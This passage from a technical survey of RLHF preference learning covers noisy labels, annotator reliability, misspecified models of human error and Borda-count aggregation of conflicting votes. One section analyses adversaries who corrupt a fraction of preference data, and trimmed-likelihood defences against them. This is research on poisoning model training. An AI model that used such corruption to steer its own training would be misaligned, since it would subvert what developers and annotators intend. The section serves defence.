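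$$\rho^{T} b^2 + \frac{c\,\log(1/\delta)}{(1-\rho)\,n}$$

with high probability, for some $\rho < 1$. More rounds remove the first term and more data the second. Here $b$ bounds the distance between the starting values and the truth, and the theorem holds only if $b$ is small enough. Far from the truth, the loss may lead elsewhere, because it is not convex in both sets of parameters at once.

Liu, Lu and Sun also derived confidence intervals for the learned scores, which a developer can use to check whether the difference between two answers' scores is larger than its uncertainty. In simulations with 200 to 600 comparisons, their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

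The researcher has to specify $\psi_0$, the known part of the annotators' reliability, in advance. Without it, doubling every $\beta$ and halving every utility would leave the predicted votes unchanged. So would reversing the sign of both, which turns good answers into bad ones and careful annotators into people who systematically pick the worse answer.

Another approach needs several votes on each comparison and a record of who cast them, but no description of the annotators. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) adapts Dawid and Skene's 1979 method for estimating observers' error rates. Each comparison has one hidden true label (A is better, B is better, or a tie), and each annotator has a table of probabilities for giving each label when each label is true. The algorithm first estimates how probable each true label is, given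 the votes and the current tables. It then recalculates the tables from those probabilities and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Each round never lowers the likelihood of the data, but the result may be only a local optimum, and the paper does not prove that the estimated labels are close to the true ones.

The method then trains the model on the estimated labels, giving less weight to contested comparisons. If all annotators were equally reliable, a 70 to 30 vote would get a weight of 0.56 and a unanimous vote 0.88. Huang and colleagues tested this on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets in which Zhang and colleagues had studied disagreement. For Llama-3-8B on MultiPref, the win rate against GPT-4's answers on the benchmark Arena-Hard rose from 43.7% with DPO to 46.6% with the full method. Estimating reliability without the weighting raised it to 45.4%, but the weighting alone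 lowered it to 42.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the Arena-Hard result fell from 78.2% to 77.1%, while scores on a different benchmark improved a little.

The method also classified more comparisons as ties, which are left out of training. The share of ties rose from 12% under simple aggregation to 29% on MultiPref, and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. Huang and colleagues interpret these ties as ambiguous cases that would have hindered training. HelpSteer2 does not record who cast each vote, so they had to treat each vote's position in the list as if it identified a person.

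### An adversary who alters part of the data

Random flips cancel on average, but an adversary can choose the changes that do the most damage. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who inspects the whole dataset and then changes up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it, including the answers as well as the labels. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attacker can move a 70–30 vote anywhere between 60–40 and 80–20. Collecting more votes doesn't help, since the attacker may change 10% of those too. The error bound therefore can't fall below a level that depends on $\varepsilon$, even with unlimited data.

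The defence uses a trimmed likelihood, fitting the scores while selecting the fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of comparisons that best match them and ignoring the rest. Because the attacker can also plant strange answers, the algorithm filters out comparisons with unusual features before this step. It then chooses a policy cautiously, much as Zhu and colleagues do.

The size of the floor depends on data coverage. If the data cover every direction in feature space, the shortfall in reward grows almost in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Under two weaker conditions, which require good coverage only relative to the target policy, it grows with $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ or $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Reducing corruption from 1% to 0.01% of the data thus lowers the bound almost 100-fold with full coverage, but only about 3-fold or 10-fold under the weaker conditions.

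These rates describe how damage grows, but the bounds are far too loose to certify a language model. For single answers, the $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ bound is proportional to $d^{3/2}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. A model with 7 billion parameters typically has $d = 4{,}096$ features. With all other constants set to 1, the bound is about 26,000 when the adversary changes 1% of the comparisons, but rewards in this setting can differ by at most 128. The bound becomes informative only when the adversary changes fewer than one comparison in four million.

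Later work extended these rates to more settings but did not improve them. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, note that linear growth in $\varepsilon$ is the best possible under full coverage. For several interacting agents, each with its own reward, they obtain nearly linear growth under full coverage and $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ growth under weaker coverage. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, address corrupted labels together with the exploitation of reward errors and a bias towards long answers.

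A more optimistic result holds if the number of bad labels is small in absolute terms. In Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, each comparison $i$ has its own shift $\delta_i$:

$$P(y^{+} \succ y^{-}) = \sigma\big(r(y^{+}) - r(y^{-}) + \delta_i\big).$$

The true shift is zero for all but $s$ comparisons. Training fits the scores and shifts together, with a penalty $\rho\,|\delta_i|$ on each shift, so it uses a shift only where a label contradicts the scores strongly enough. This limits the gradient of each comparison's loss with respect to its score gap to a magnitude of at most $\rho$. Under the ordinary loss, that magnitude is close to 1 when a label contradicts a large gap.

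If there are $N$ combinations of prompt and answer, the squared error in the learned rewards is at most of the order $(s+N)/n$. When $s$ is at most $N$, the bound has the same order as for clean data. If bad labels are a fixed share of the dataset, $s/n$ stays constant and the error does not vanish, as in the results of Mandal and colleagues.

However, the theorem shows only that ordinary training tolerates a small number of errors, not that the shifts help. It sets the penalty so high that each unit of shift adds as much to the training objective as one unit of loss on a single comparison. The logistic loss always falls by less than one unit for each unit of shift, so the best shifts are all zero and the method reduces to ordinary training. The evidence for the shifts comes from experiments on three simulated robots, where Bukharin and colleagues report better results than standard training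 under each of three kinds of simulated error. One kind mimics people who give too much weight to the end of a clip.

When feedback keeps arriving during training, the damage from mislabelled comparisons accumulates. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026), $M$ sources each judge one new comparison in each of $K$ rounds. Each source's choice probabilities differ from those of an ideal annotator by a total of at most $\omega$ over all rounds. The smallest achievable total shortfall in reward is then of the order $\sqrt{K/M} + \omega$, up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000 rounds and $\omega = 100$, going from one source to 100 reduces this expression from 200 to 110, and adding more sources can reduce it by at most another 10. Pooling all labels as if they were unbiased can lead to a shortfall as large as $\omega\sqrt{K}$,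 or 10,000 here, which amounts to learning nothing.

A source whose probabilities are off by a single percentage point in every round uses up that budget of 100. If sources persistently differ from the ideal, $\omega$ grows in proportion to $K$, and the bound no longer guarantees that the shortfall per round approaches zero.

### Flips that depend on the example

Ordinary mistakes are neither uniform nor malicious. Annotators may slip more often on long answers or on pairs that are close in quality. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore gave each comparison its own flip rate $\varepsilon(x)$, which a small logistic model predicts from the length of the answers, how predictable the text is, and the difference in score. Their method, flipping-aware DPO, minimises

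$$-\log\big((1-\varepsilon(x))\,p + \varepsilon(x)\,(1-p)\big),$$

where $p$ is the policy's predicted chance of the recorded preference without flips. If the predicted flip rate is 50%, the comparison has no influence, and above 50% training reverses the label.

Xu and colleagues proved that if the flip rates are right, minimising this loss recovers the same preferences as clean data would. They also proved that if the preferences are right, training finds the correct flip rates. Neither result shows that training finds both when neither is right at the start. An observed win rate of 70% fits a true rate of 70% with no flips, 75% with 10% flips or 100% with 30% flips, so the method has to use patterns across many comparisons to separate preferences from flips. In practice, it first trains the flip model on what the language model learns early on, because neural networks tend to learn general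 patterns before they memorise individual labels.

To test this, the researchers flipped labels in two preference datasets and trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on them. One dataset, UltraFeedback, contains judgments by AI models. The other, HH_Golden, is a version of Anthropic's dialogue data in which the preferred and rejected answers are far apart in quality. The table shows how often the trained policy ranked a clean test pair correctly.

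| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | Robust DPO | Flipping-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |
| HH_Golden | 0% | 98.9% | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| HH_Golden | 20% | 83.5% | 87.8% | 98.1% |
| HH_Golden | 40% | 58.6% | 56.8% | 98.8% |

Robust DPO had recovered completely from 40% flips in the film review experiment, but here it did no better than ordinary DPO because the researchers chose the flips differently. They built a random model of flip probabilities and reversed every pair to which it gave a probability above 80%. Some kinds of pairs therefore had consistently reversed labels, while the rest had no reversed labels. The flip rate in the reversed group was far above one half, which violates the central assumption of robust DPO. Flipping-aware DPO had an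 advantage because its noise model was similar to the one that produced the flips, although the researchers gave it only the features based on length.

Ranking accuracy does not fully predict the quality of what a model writes. After ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, a model ranked test pairs almost at chance, but its answers still beat those of the model before preference training 64% of the time, compared with 67% without flips. On HH_Golden, the same level of flipping cut this win rate from 87% to 27%. Flips also affected larger models. With 40% flips on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B ranked 65% of pairs correctly after ordinary DPO and 79% after flipping-aware DPO.

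### When the supposed errors are a minority's views

All of these methods assume that a vote against the right answer is a mistake. Suppose instead that 70 of 100 annotators really prefer A, 30 really prefer B, and a developer treats the 30 as flips. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the corrected win rate is

$$\frac{0.7-0.3}{1-2\times 0.3} = \frac{0.4}{0.4} = 1.$$

Each recorded vote now counts as 1.75 votes for the chosen answer and −0.75 votes for the other one, so A ends up with 100 votes and B with none. The corrected loss keeps falling as the score gap grows, so the policy moves towards giving A every time, whatever the strength of the drift penalty. The correction is meant for prompts where one answer is right, such as who the president of South Africa is. If the prompt asks for a drink and 30 people prefer tea, the same correction to identical votes removes their preference from the learned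 values.

A developer could easily estimate a flip rate of 0.3 from how often annotators disagree. If everyone makes mistakes at the same rate $\varepsilon$, two annotators disagree with probability $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. In the running example they disagree 42% of the time, which gives $\varepsilon = 0.3$. InstructGPT's annotators disagreed 27.4% of the time. If all of that disagreement were error, the flip rate would be 16%, and the correction would turn a 70% win rate into 80%.

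Trimming removes the minority's votes in a similar way, because they fit the model worst. The table shows the win rate for A that each method fits to the 70-to-30 vote at each level of damage the developer assumes.

| Method | 10% assumed damage | 30% assumed damage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic loss | 70% | 70% |
| Conservative DPO | 66% | 58% |
| Robust DPO | 75% | 100% |
| Trimmed likelihood | 78% | 100% |

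The method of Bukharin and colleagues does not assume what share of comparisons is mislabelled, but with a penalty of $\rho = 0.1$ it fits a win rate of 96%. Conservative DPO is the only one of these methods that moves the result towards the minority, because its correction for flipped labels goes in the wrong direction.

An algorithm that estimates annotators' reliability can count dissenting votes as evidence for the majority's answer, rather than just ignoring them. Suppose the same 70 and 30 people disagree on every comparison, and each can only choose A or B. An algorithm like that of Huang and colleagues, if it starts from the majority's labels, estimates that the 70 are always right and the 30 always wrong. It then counts a vote for B by one of the 30 as evidence for A. The data would fit equally well if the 30 were always right, so the majority prevails only because the algorithm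 started from its labels. Huang and colleagues write that their hidden true label is a way of combining conflicting judgments and need not be objectively correct, but the calculation still treats consistent disagreement with it as unreliability.

Flip rates that depend on the example carry a similar risk for particular tastes. Zhang and colleagues found that length was the most common source of disagreement, and it is also the first feature that Xu and colleagues use to predict mistakes. If a minority consistently prefers short answers, a flip model can learn that labels are unreliable wherever two answers differ greatly in length. Training will then discount or reverse the labels that record this preference.

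## What happens when the assumed model of human error is wrong

Every guarantee against noise assumes a model of how people err, because a learning algorithm must infer people's values from their choices alone. If the model is wrong, more data narrow the confidence interval around a wrong answer. Most proofs about this problem come from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Comparisons are a simple case, in which the behaviour is picking one of two answers.

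### Why behaviour alone does not reveal values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the correct model of human error cannot be learned from observation alone. They write a person's policy as $\pi = p(R)$, where the reward function $R$ describes what the person values and the planner $p$ turns those values into actions, with all the person's biases and slips. To give the algorithm the best possible chance, they assume it already knows $\pi$ perfectly and so can predict what the person would do in any situation.

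Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces a given policy $\pi$, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs $\pi$. The paper gives an example from poker in which Alice holds a strong hand, Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and judge the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge the odds from his confidence. The two motives are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. Similarly, a 70 to 30 vote for answer A may come from people who tend to pick the better answer, people who tend to pick the worse one, or people who find the answers equally good and favour whichever appears first.

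An algorithm that cannot rule out any reward function cannot act safely. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem on corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy the algorithm adopts, there is some reward function under which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

Scientists often choose among explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and consider three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour:

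- The person values nothing and follows $\pi$ by rote.
- The person values only doing what $\pi$ prescribes, and does it perfectly.
- The person values only departing from $\pi$, and always does the opposite of what they value.

Each of these absurd explanations takes a program for $\pi$ plus a few lines. The true pair $(p, R)$ cannot be much shorter than a program for $\pi$, because applying $p$ to $R$ computes $\pi$. The absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest. A few more lines also turn the true pair into $(-p, -R)$, which describes a person with the opposite values who pursues them backwards. Counting running time as well as length does not remove the problem.

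The last step of the argument is the conjecture that the true pair is noticeably more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the true pair has to include the size of every bias, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people pay for chocolate more than what they pay for wine. This shows that the true pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the absurd ones, because human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program for it might compute it from the person's real values and biases. The same reasoning would count against physics, where a "law" that lists every event is not much longer than the shortest description of those events. The reversed pair is harder to dismiss, because even if the true pair is the simplest, the reversed pair is only slightly longer, and under a standard simplicity prior each extra bit only halves an explanation's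 probability.

### Assumptions that break the tie

People routinely judge what others want and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people value or how rational they are that observation alone cannot justify. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) gives the example that people are at least weakly rational. In an optimistic scenario, a few such assumptions and some labelled examples of biases would let an algorithm interpret psychology papers and fiction and learn the rest from them. In a pessimistic one, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few examples to separate them. Armstrong argues that anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a person's judgment, is formally very close to a taste. If there is no clear boundary between biases and preferences, a more intelligent algorithm would not help.

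A modest version of the assumption is that each person comparing two answers picks the one they value more at least slightly more than half the time. If all annotators also share one utility function, a 70 to 30 vote for A means that A is better, which rules out both that B is better and that the two are equally good.

This assumption gives only the order of the answers. To estimate how much better one answer is than another, a developer needs a full formula such as Bradley–Terry. The assumption is also false wherever most people err in the same direction. If a fluent but wrong answer fools 70 of 100 annotators, a method that relies on the assumption will treat their mistake as something they value, and developers can't detect the error from the votes alone.

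### How much error a model tolerates

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies exactly which departures from the standard models are harmless when data are unlimited. One of these models, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of an action proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's value. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

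Which mistakes in the model are harmless depends on how the learned reward will be used. If the reward only has to identify the best policies, the model can be wrong as long as people take every action with nonzero probability and the best actions most often. If the reward has to rank all policies correctly, the only harmless mistake is a wrong value of $\beta$. If the model instead assumes that people always choose optimally, no mistake is harmless.

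For a single person, a wrong $\beta$ does little damage as long as the true value is the same in every situation. Assuming half the true value doubles the learned utilities and leaves every ranking unchanged, although in RLHF it also weakens the drift penalty relative to the scores. If the person chooses more consistently between pieces of code than between poems, even when the options differ equally in value, the learned utilities will overstate the differences in code relative to those in poems, and a policy that trades one against the other will favour code too much.

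*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how large the errors in the learned reward can get. It uses a distance between reward functions that is 0 if both rank all policies the same way and is at most 1. The paper proves that, for any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed behaviour can make the distance between the learned and true rewards arbitrarily close to 1.

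This can happen when two options are nearly tied. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and a person's utility is 10.01 for A and 10 for B, so they choose A 50.25% of the time. If the assumed model is off by half a percentage point, the algorithm concludes that B is better. Because the distance ignores scale, this reversal counts as a complete failure, even though choosing B lowers the person's utility by only 0.01. Near a tie, an error of one percentage point in the win rate shifts the inferred utility gap by about $0.04/\beta$. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, that shift is negligible at $\beta = 1$, but at $\beta = 0.05$ it is 0.8, most of the scale.

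They also proved that even the slightest error in the assumed discount rate, which determines how much people value later rewards relative to earlier ones, can produce a distance of 0.5. This matters much more for feedback on long tasks than when annotators compare two finished answers.

### When better models of people give better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, though they too began with a negative result. For any dataset of continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a steering wheel, they constructed a hypothetical human who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model but whose true reward parameters are far from the inferred ones, with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

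In an example from Hong and colleagues, the human overweights a tiny interval around the one observed action by a factor of a billion, but only if the true parameter is close to zero. The interval is so narrow that the bias barely changes overall behaviour. But it makes the observed action strong evidence that the parameter is close to zero, and an algorithm with the wrong model doesn't account for this. They consider such a case unlikely because the bias has to fall exactly on the actions in the dataset.

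Their positive result bounds the error by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between what people really do, $\pi^*$, and the assumed model $\tilde\pi$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones and $s$ for the situations people encounter. If a better model of people halves the divergence, the bound on the squared error halves too. The theorem requires strong log-concavity, which means that the log-probability of every choice must curve downwards as a function of the reward parameters, at a rate of at least $c$.

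For a single comparison, the Bradley–Terry formula meets this condition if the utility gap is bounded. With $\beta = 1$, the factor $2/c$ is about 10 if gaps go up to 0.85 (a 70% win rate) and about 200 if they go up to 4.6 (99%). Real behaviour must also meet the condition, and even simple slips can violate it. If people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the log-probability of choosing the worse answer becomes convex instead of concave once the gap exceeds about 1.5.

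Hong and colleagues tested the prediction in small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. They trained a policy to imitate ten human players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. As the assumed model moved from near-optimal play towards this policy, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. The unknown reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad, which is far simpler than the values behind judgments of text.

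*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found in simulations that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality hurt inference far more than the irrationality did. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a poor reward nearby because they have not noticed a better one further away. Under the Boltzmann model, this choice looks like evidence that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one.

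Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between parameters. Doubling every utility moves the parameters a long way without changing any ranking, while two reward functions with tiny, opposite values are close together but rank everything in opposite orders. They also object that the theorem assumes a unique best-fitting reward function, which most real problems lack.

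### Comparisons that do not fit Bradley–Terry

Small errors in comparison data matter most when votes are nearly unanimous. A comparison has only two outcomes, so there is no narrow interval of actions in which a bias could go unnoticed. At a 70% win rate, an error of one percentage point changes the inferred score gap by about 0.05. At 99%, the same error means the true gap could be arbitrarily large. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) showed that such errors spread to predictions about other pairs. If A and C each beat B 99% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts an even split between A and C. If A's win rate over B is really 99.9%, A's predicted win rate over C rises to 91%.

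With three or more answers, the win rates also have to be consistent with one another for Bradley–Terry scores to fit them. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, then under Bradley–Terry A must beat C 84% of the time. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) examines when comparison data can satisfy such requirements. Ordinary mistakes can violate them even when annotators agree. Suppose everyone thinks A is better than B and B is better than C, but picks the worse answer 30% of the time on every pair. All three win rates are then 70%, and no set of scores reproduces them. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the best fit predicts 64% for A against B and for B against C, and 76% for A against C. The order is right, but the gaps between scores do not measure anyone's utilities. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*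 (2026) defines the scores in such cases as the Bradley–Terry scores whose log-odds come closest to the observed ones.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) extends guarantees for preference learning to data that violate the Bradley–Terry model, but with an extra error term that more data do not eliminate. This term is the lowest average loss that any allowed scoring function achieves minus the loss from fitting every pair separately. In the example, these losses are 0.619 and 0.611 per comparison.

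Another option is to learn the curve from the data instead of assuming it is logistic. The method in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) alternates between fitting the curve and fitting the scores, and assumes only that a larger score gap never lowers the win rate. It can fit the example perfectly with a curve that gives 70% for every positive gap. But a gap of 0.1 and a gap of 10 then predict the same win rate, so the scores again give only a ranking.

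A developer can also aim for a high win rate against the reference policy instead of high utility, since votes measure win rates directly. Liu, Shi and Sun describe one such method, DRPO, whose estimate converges to the right value if either the preference model or the model of the reference policy is correct. This protects against a wrong preference model, but not against mistaken votes.

Mistakes may also affect only some prompts. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) considers two possible reward functions that differ only on a small share of prompts, where the labels are biased. If these prompts make up 1% of the total, about 99 of every 100 randomly chosen comparisons do not help to tell the two reward functions apart. The paper proves a lower bound on the loss from confusing them when comparisons are limited, even if the algorithm chooses each question based on earlier answers. The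 remedy is a source that identifies the affected prompts, so that the algorithm can concentrate its questions there.

Lowering $\beta$ for a whole topic on which people are biased also discounts their sound judgments on that topic. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) therefore adjusts $\beta$ for each piece of feedback.

### When the more decisive group wins

A wrong $\beta$ is harmless for one person, but not for a population with different values. Take two groups of equal size. For everyone in the first group, A has utility 1 and B has utility 0. For everyone in the second, it is the other way round. The first group chooses with sharpness 4 and the second with sharpness 1. The win rate of A is then

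$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(4) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-1) \approx \tfrac12\,(0.982 + 0.269) \approx 0.63.$$

The two answers are equally good on average, but A wins 63% of comparisons, so standard training gives A a score 0.51 higher. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often and $\lambda = 0.1$, the trained policy gives A more than 99% of the time. Collecting more votes doesn't correct this, because A still wins 63% of them.

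The more decisive group's preferred answer can win most comparisons even when that group's preference is weaker. If its members value A only 0.5 more than B, A wins 57% of comparisons, although B is better on average by 0.25. Everyone in this example picks their preferred answer more often than not. The modest assumption about rationality therefore holds for each person, but it is not enough to determine which answer is better for the population.

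If each person were asked twice, 39% of the second group would contradict themselves, compared with 4% of the first. But the second group would be just as inconsistent if its members chose with sharpness 4 and valued B only 0.25 more than A, and then A would be better on average. Estimating each group's reliability makes matters worse if the method assumes that both groups have the same values. Liu, Lu and Sun's model allows negative sharpness, which they interpret as non-expert or adversarial behaviour. It would fit these votes perfectly with a sharpness of 4 for the first group and −1 for the second, and so treat the second group's values as errors.

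Annotators' reliability can correlate with their views. In PluriHarms, stricter raters were more consistent: Ghafouri and colleagues found a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm rating. If stricter annotators are also more decisive when they compare answers, a reward model that assumes everyone is equally decisive will give their views disproportionate influence.

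## How standard training combines conflicting judgments

When a prompt has only two answers, standard training gives the higher score to the one that wins more comparisons. Most prompts have many possible answers, and often no set of scores fits the votes on every pair. Training then produces compromise scores that rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders them by their average share of the votes against each other answer.

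### Scores follow average win rates

The Borda score of an answer is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative:

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big].$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of answers in the dataset, and $P(y \succ z)$ is the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$. An answer compared with itself counts as a tie, so $P(y \succ y) = 1/2$. By the theorem, if training has unlimited comparisons and can give each answer any score, the fitted scores rank the answers in the same order as their Borda scores.

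The proof takes a few lines. Halpern and colleagues start from the average logistic loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big],$$

whose derivative with respect to the score of one answer $y$ is

$$D(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)-P(y\succ z)\big].$$

At the minimum this derivative is zero, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big]=\mathrm{Borda}(y).$$

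The left-hand side is the average win rate that the fitted scores predict for $y$. It equals $f(r(y))$, where $f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{z}[\sigma(t-r(z))]$ is the same function for every answer and rises with $t$. The fitted scores therefore rank the answers in the same order as the Borda scores.

The proof does not require people to choose by the Bradley–Terry formula. The trained model matches each answer's average win rate even if its prediction for every pair is wrong.

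Halpern and colleagues trace the last equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking the players in a tournament. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957, but they all assumed that the data followed the model. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) stated the result in nearly its present form. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved it for RLHF. It uses "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is, which instructions they followed or what mistake they made. The theorem covers all of these, so training averages over people's values and their mistakes in the same way.

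Real training meets neither condition of the theorem. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) bounds the error in Borda scores estimated from a sample. With ten equally common answers and a 5% chance of failure, the bound needs at least about 480 comparisons on a single prompt, whereas MultiPref has four judgments per pair. A real reward model also computes its scores from shared features, so changing the score of one answer changes the scores of others. The theorem therefore describes the target of training, which a particular reward model may miss.

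### Five voters and three colours

The Borda winner can differ from the majority's favourite. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025), five people rank three colours from best to worst. Two rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green.

Three of the five people prefer blue to everything else. But red wins 7 of its 10 comparisons, two against blue and five against green, while blue wins 6 and green wins 2. If the data contain every pair equally often, red's fitted score is 0.31 higher than blue's. The fitted scores predict that 58% of people prefer red to blue and 82% prefer red to green. The actual figures are 40% and 100%. The predicted and actual percentages both average 70%, as they must according to the proof.

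With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a reference policy that names each colour equally often, the trained policy names red more than 95% of the time. Without green in the data, blue would win 60% of comparisons with red and get the higher score.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that a system should return blue here. Red is also defensible, because everyone ranks it first or second, while two people rank blue last.

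### Which answers the dataset contains

Green's presence changes the result even though Green wins nothing. More generally, an answer's Borda score depends on its opponents, and therefore on which answers were sampled for the dataset.

Suppose again that 70 of 100 annotators prefer A to B, and add a third answer, C. From best to worst, the 70 rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 30 rank them B, C, A. All 100 annotators prefer B to C, but only 70 prefer A to C, so each additional comparison with C helps B more than A. If C makes up a share $c$ of the sampled answers, A's Borda score exceeds B's by $0.2 - 0.5c$. A therefore scores higher when $c$ is below 40%, and B scores higher when $c$ is above 40%, although 70 of the 100 annotators prefer A to B in both cases.

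Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, found that a much smaller change can be enough. In their example, two groups of equal size choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with these utilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

If A and B are equally common in the data, raising the share of C from 0.02 to 0.04 moves A ahead of B, with the switch at about 0.037. Even unlimited data would not prevent this, because the loss causes it, not sampling error.

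The example works with such a small share because A and B are almost tied, with 50.2% of annotators preferring B. At a share of 0.04, the two scores are nearly equal, so the trained policy would hardly change. The effect becomes noticeable when all three answers are equally common, because A's score is then about 0.07 higher than B's. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a uniform reference policy, the trained policy then gives A about twice as often as B, even though B is better on average. Halving everyone's choice sharpness reverses the order again.

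None of this can happen if all annotators share one utility function and choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, because the Borda score then ranks answers by utility whatever the sample. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee and Balcan, 2026) studies a common way of building datasets, in which a developer samples $N$ answers and pairs the best with a rejected one. It shows that, with a single underlying reward, $N$ and the sampling distribution affect the learned scores but not their order for some versions of this procedure. When annotators disagree, the order can change as well. Near-copies of an answer can also change the order, because they give that answer more weight among the opponents.

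### Middling answers and a survey on electric cars

Shirali and colleagues also show how training can favour an answer that nobody likes much. Three groups of equal size judge summaries of different lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third group | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility but the highest Borda score. It beats the short summary in the first and third groups, and the long one in the second and third. Borda scores give little weight to the strong preferences of the people who lose each vote.

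With these utilities, the medium summary wins only 50.3% of comparisons against either of the others, a score advantage of about 0.013. The problem grows as annotators become more consistent. If everyone always picked the summary they prefer, the medium one would win 67% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a uniform reference policy, the trained policy would then write a medium summary 99.8% of the time.

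Shirali and colleagues looked for such cases in Pew Research Center surveys. In one, 5,101 people said how likely they were to seriously consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers divided respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and people who lean to neither party (7%), and estimated each group's utility for each reply from how often the group chose it. When all replies were equally common as alternatives, "not too likely" had the highest Borda score, although it was each group's second or third choice. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility, and was the first choice of Republicans and the second choice of people who lean to neither party. Moving 20 percentage points of sampling probability between replies was enough to change the Borda winner.

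Across 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, changing the sampling probabilities could alter the Borda ranking on 306 questions (20%) and the winner on 136. For half of the 306, a shift of less than 23 points was enough to alter the ranking. The researchers searched for the smallest shift that would do so, and ordinary variation between datasets would alter fewer rankings than these figures suggest.

The survey is also an indirect test, because people who reply "not at all likely" are describing their own plans, and it is unclear what utility they would get if others gave the same reply. The estimates give everyone in a party the same utilities and treat differences in their replies as chance. The paper criticises this same assumption in RLHF.

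### Why Borda often gives a reasonable answer

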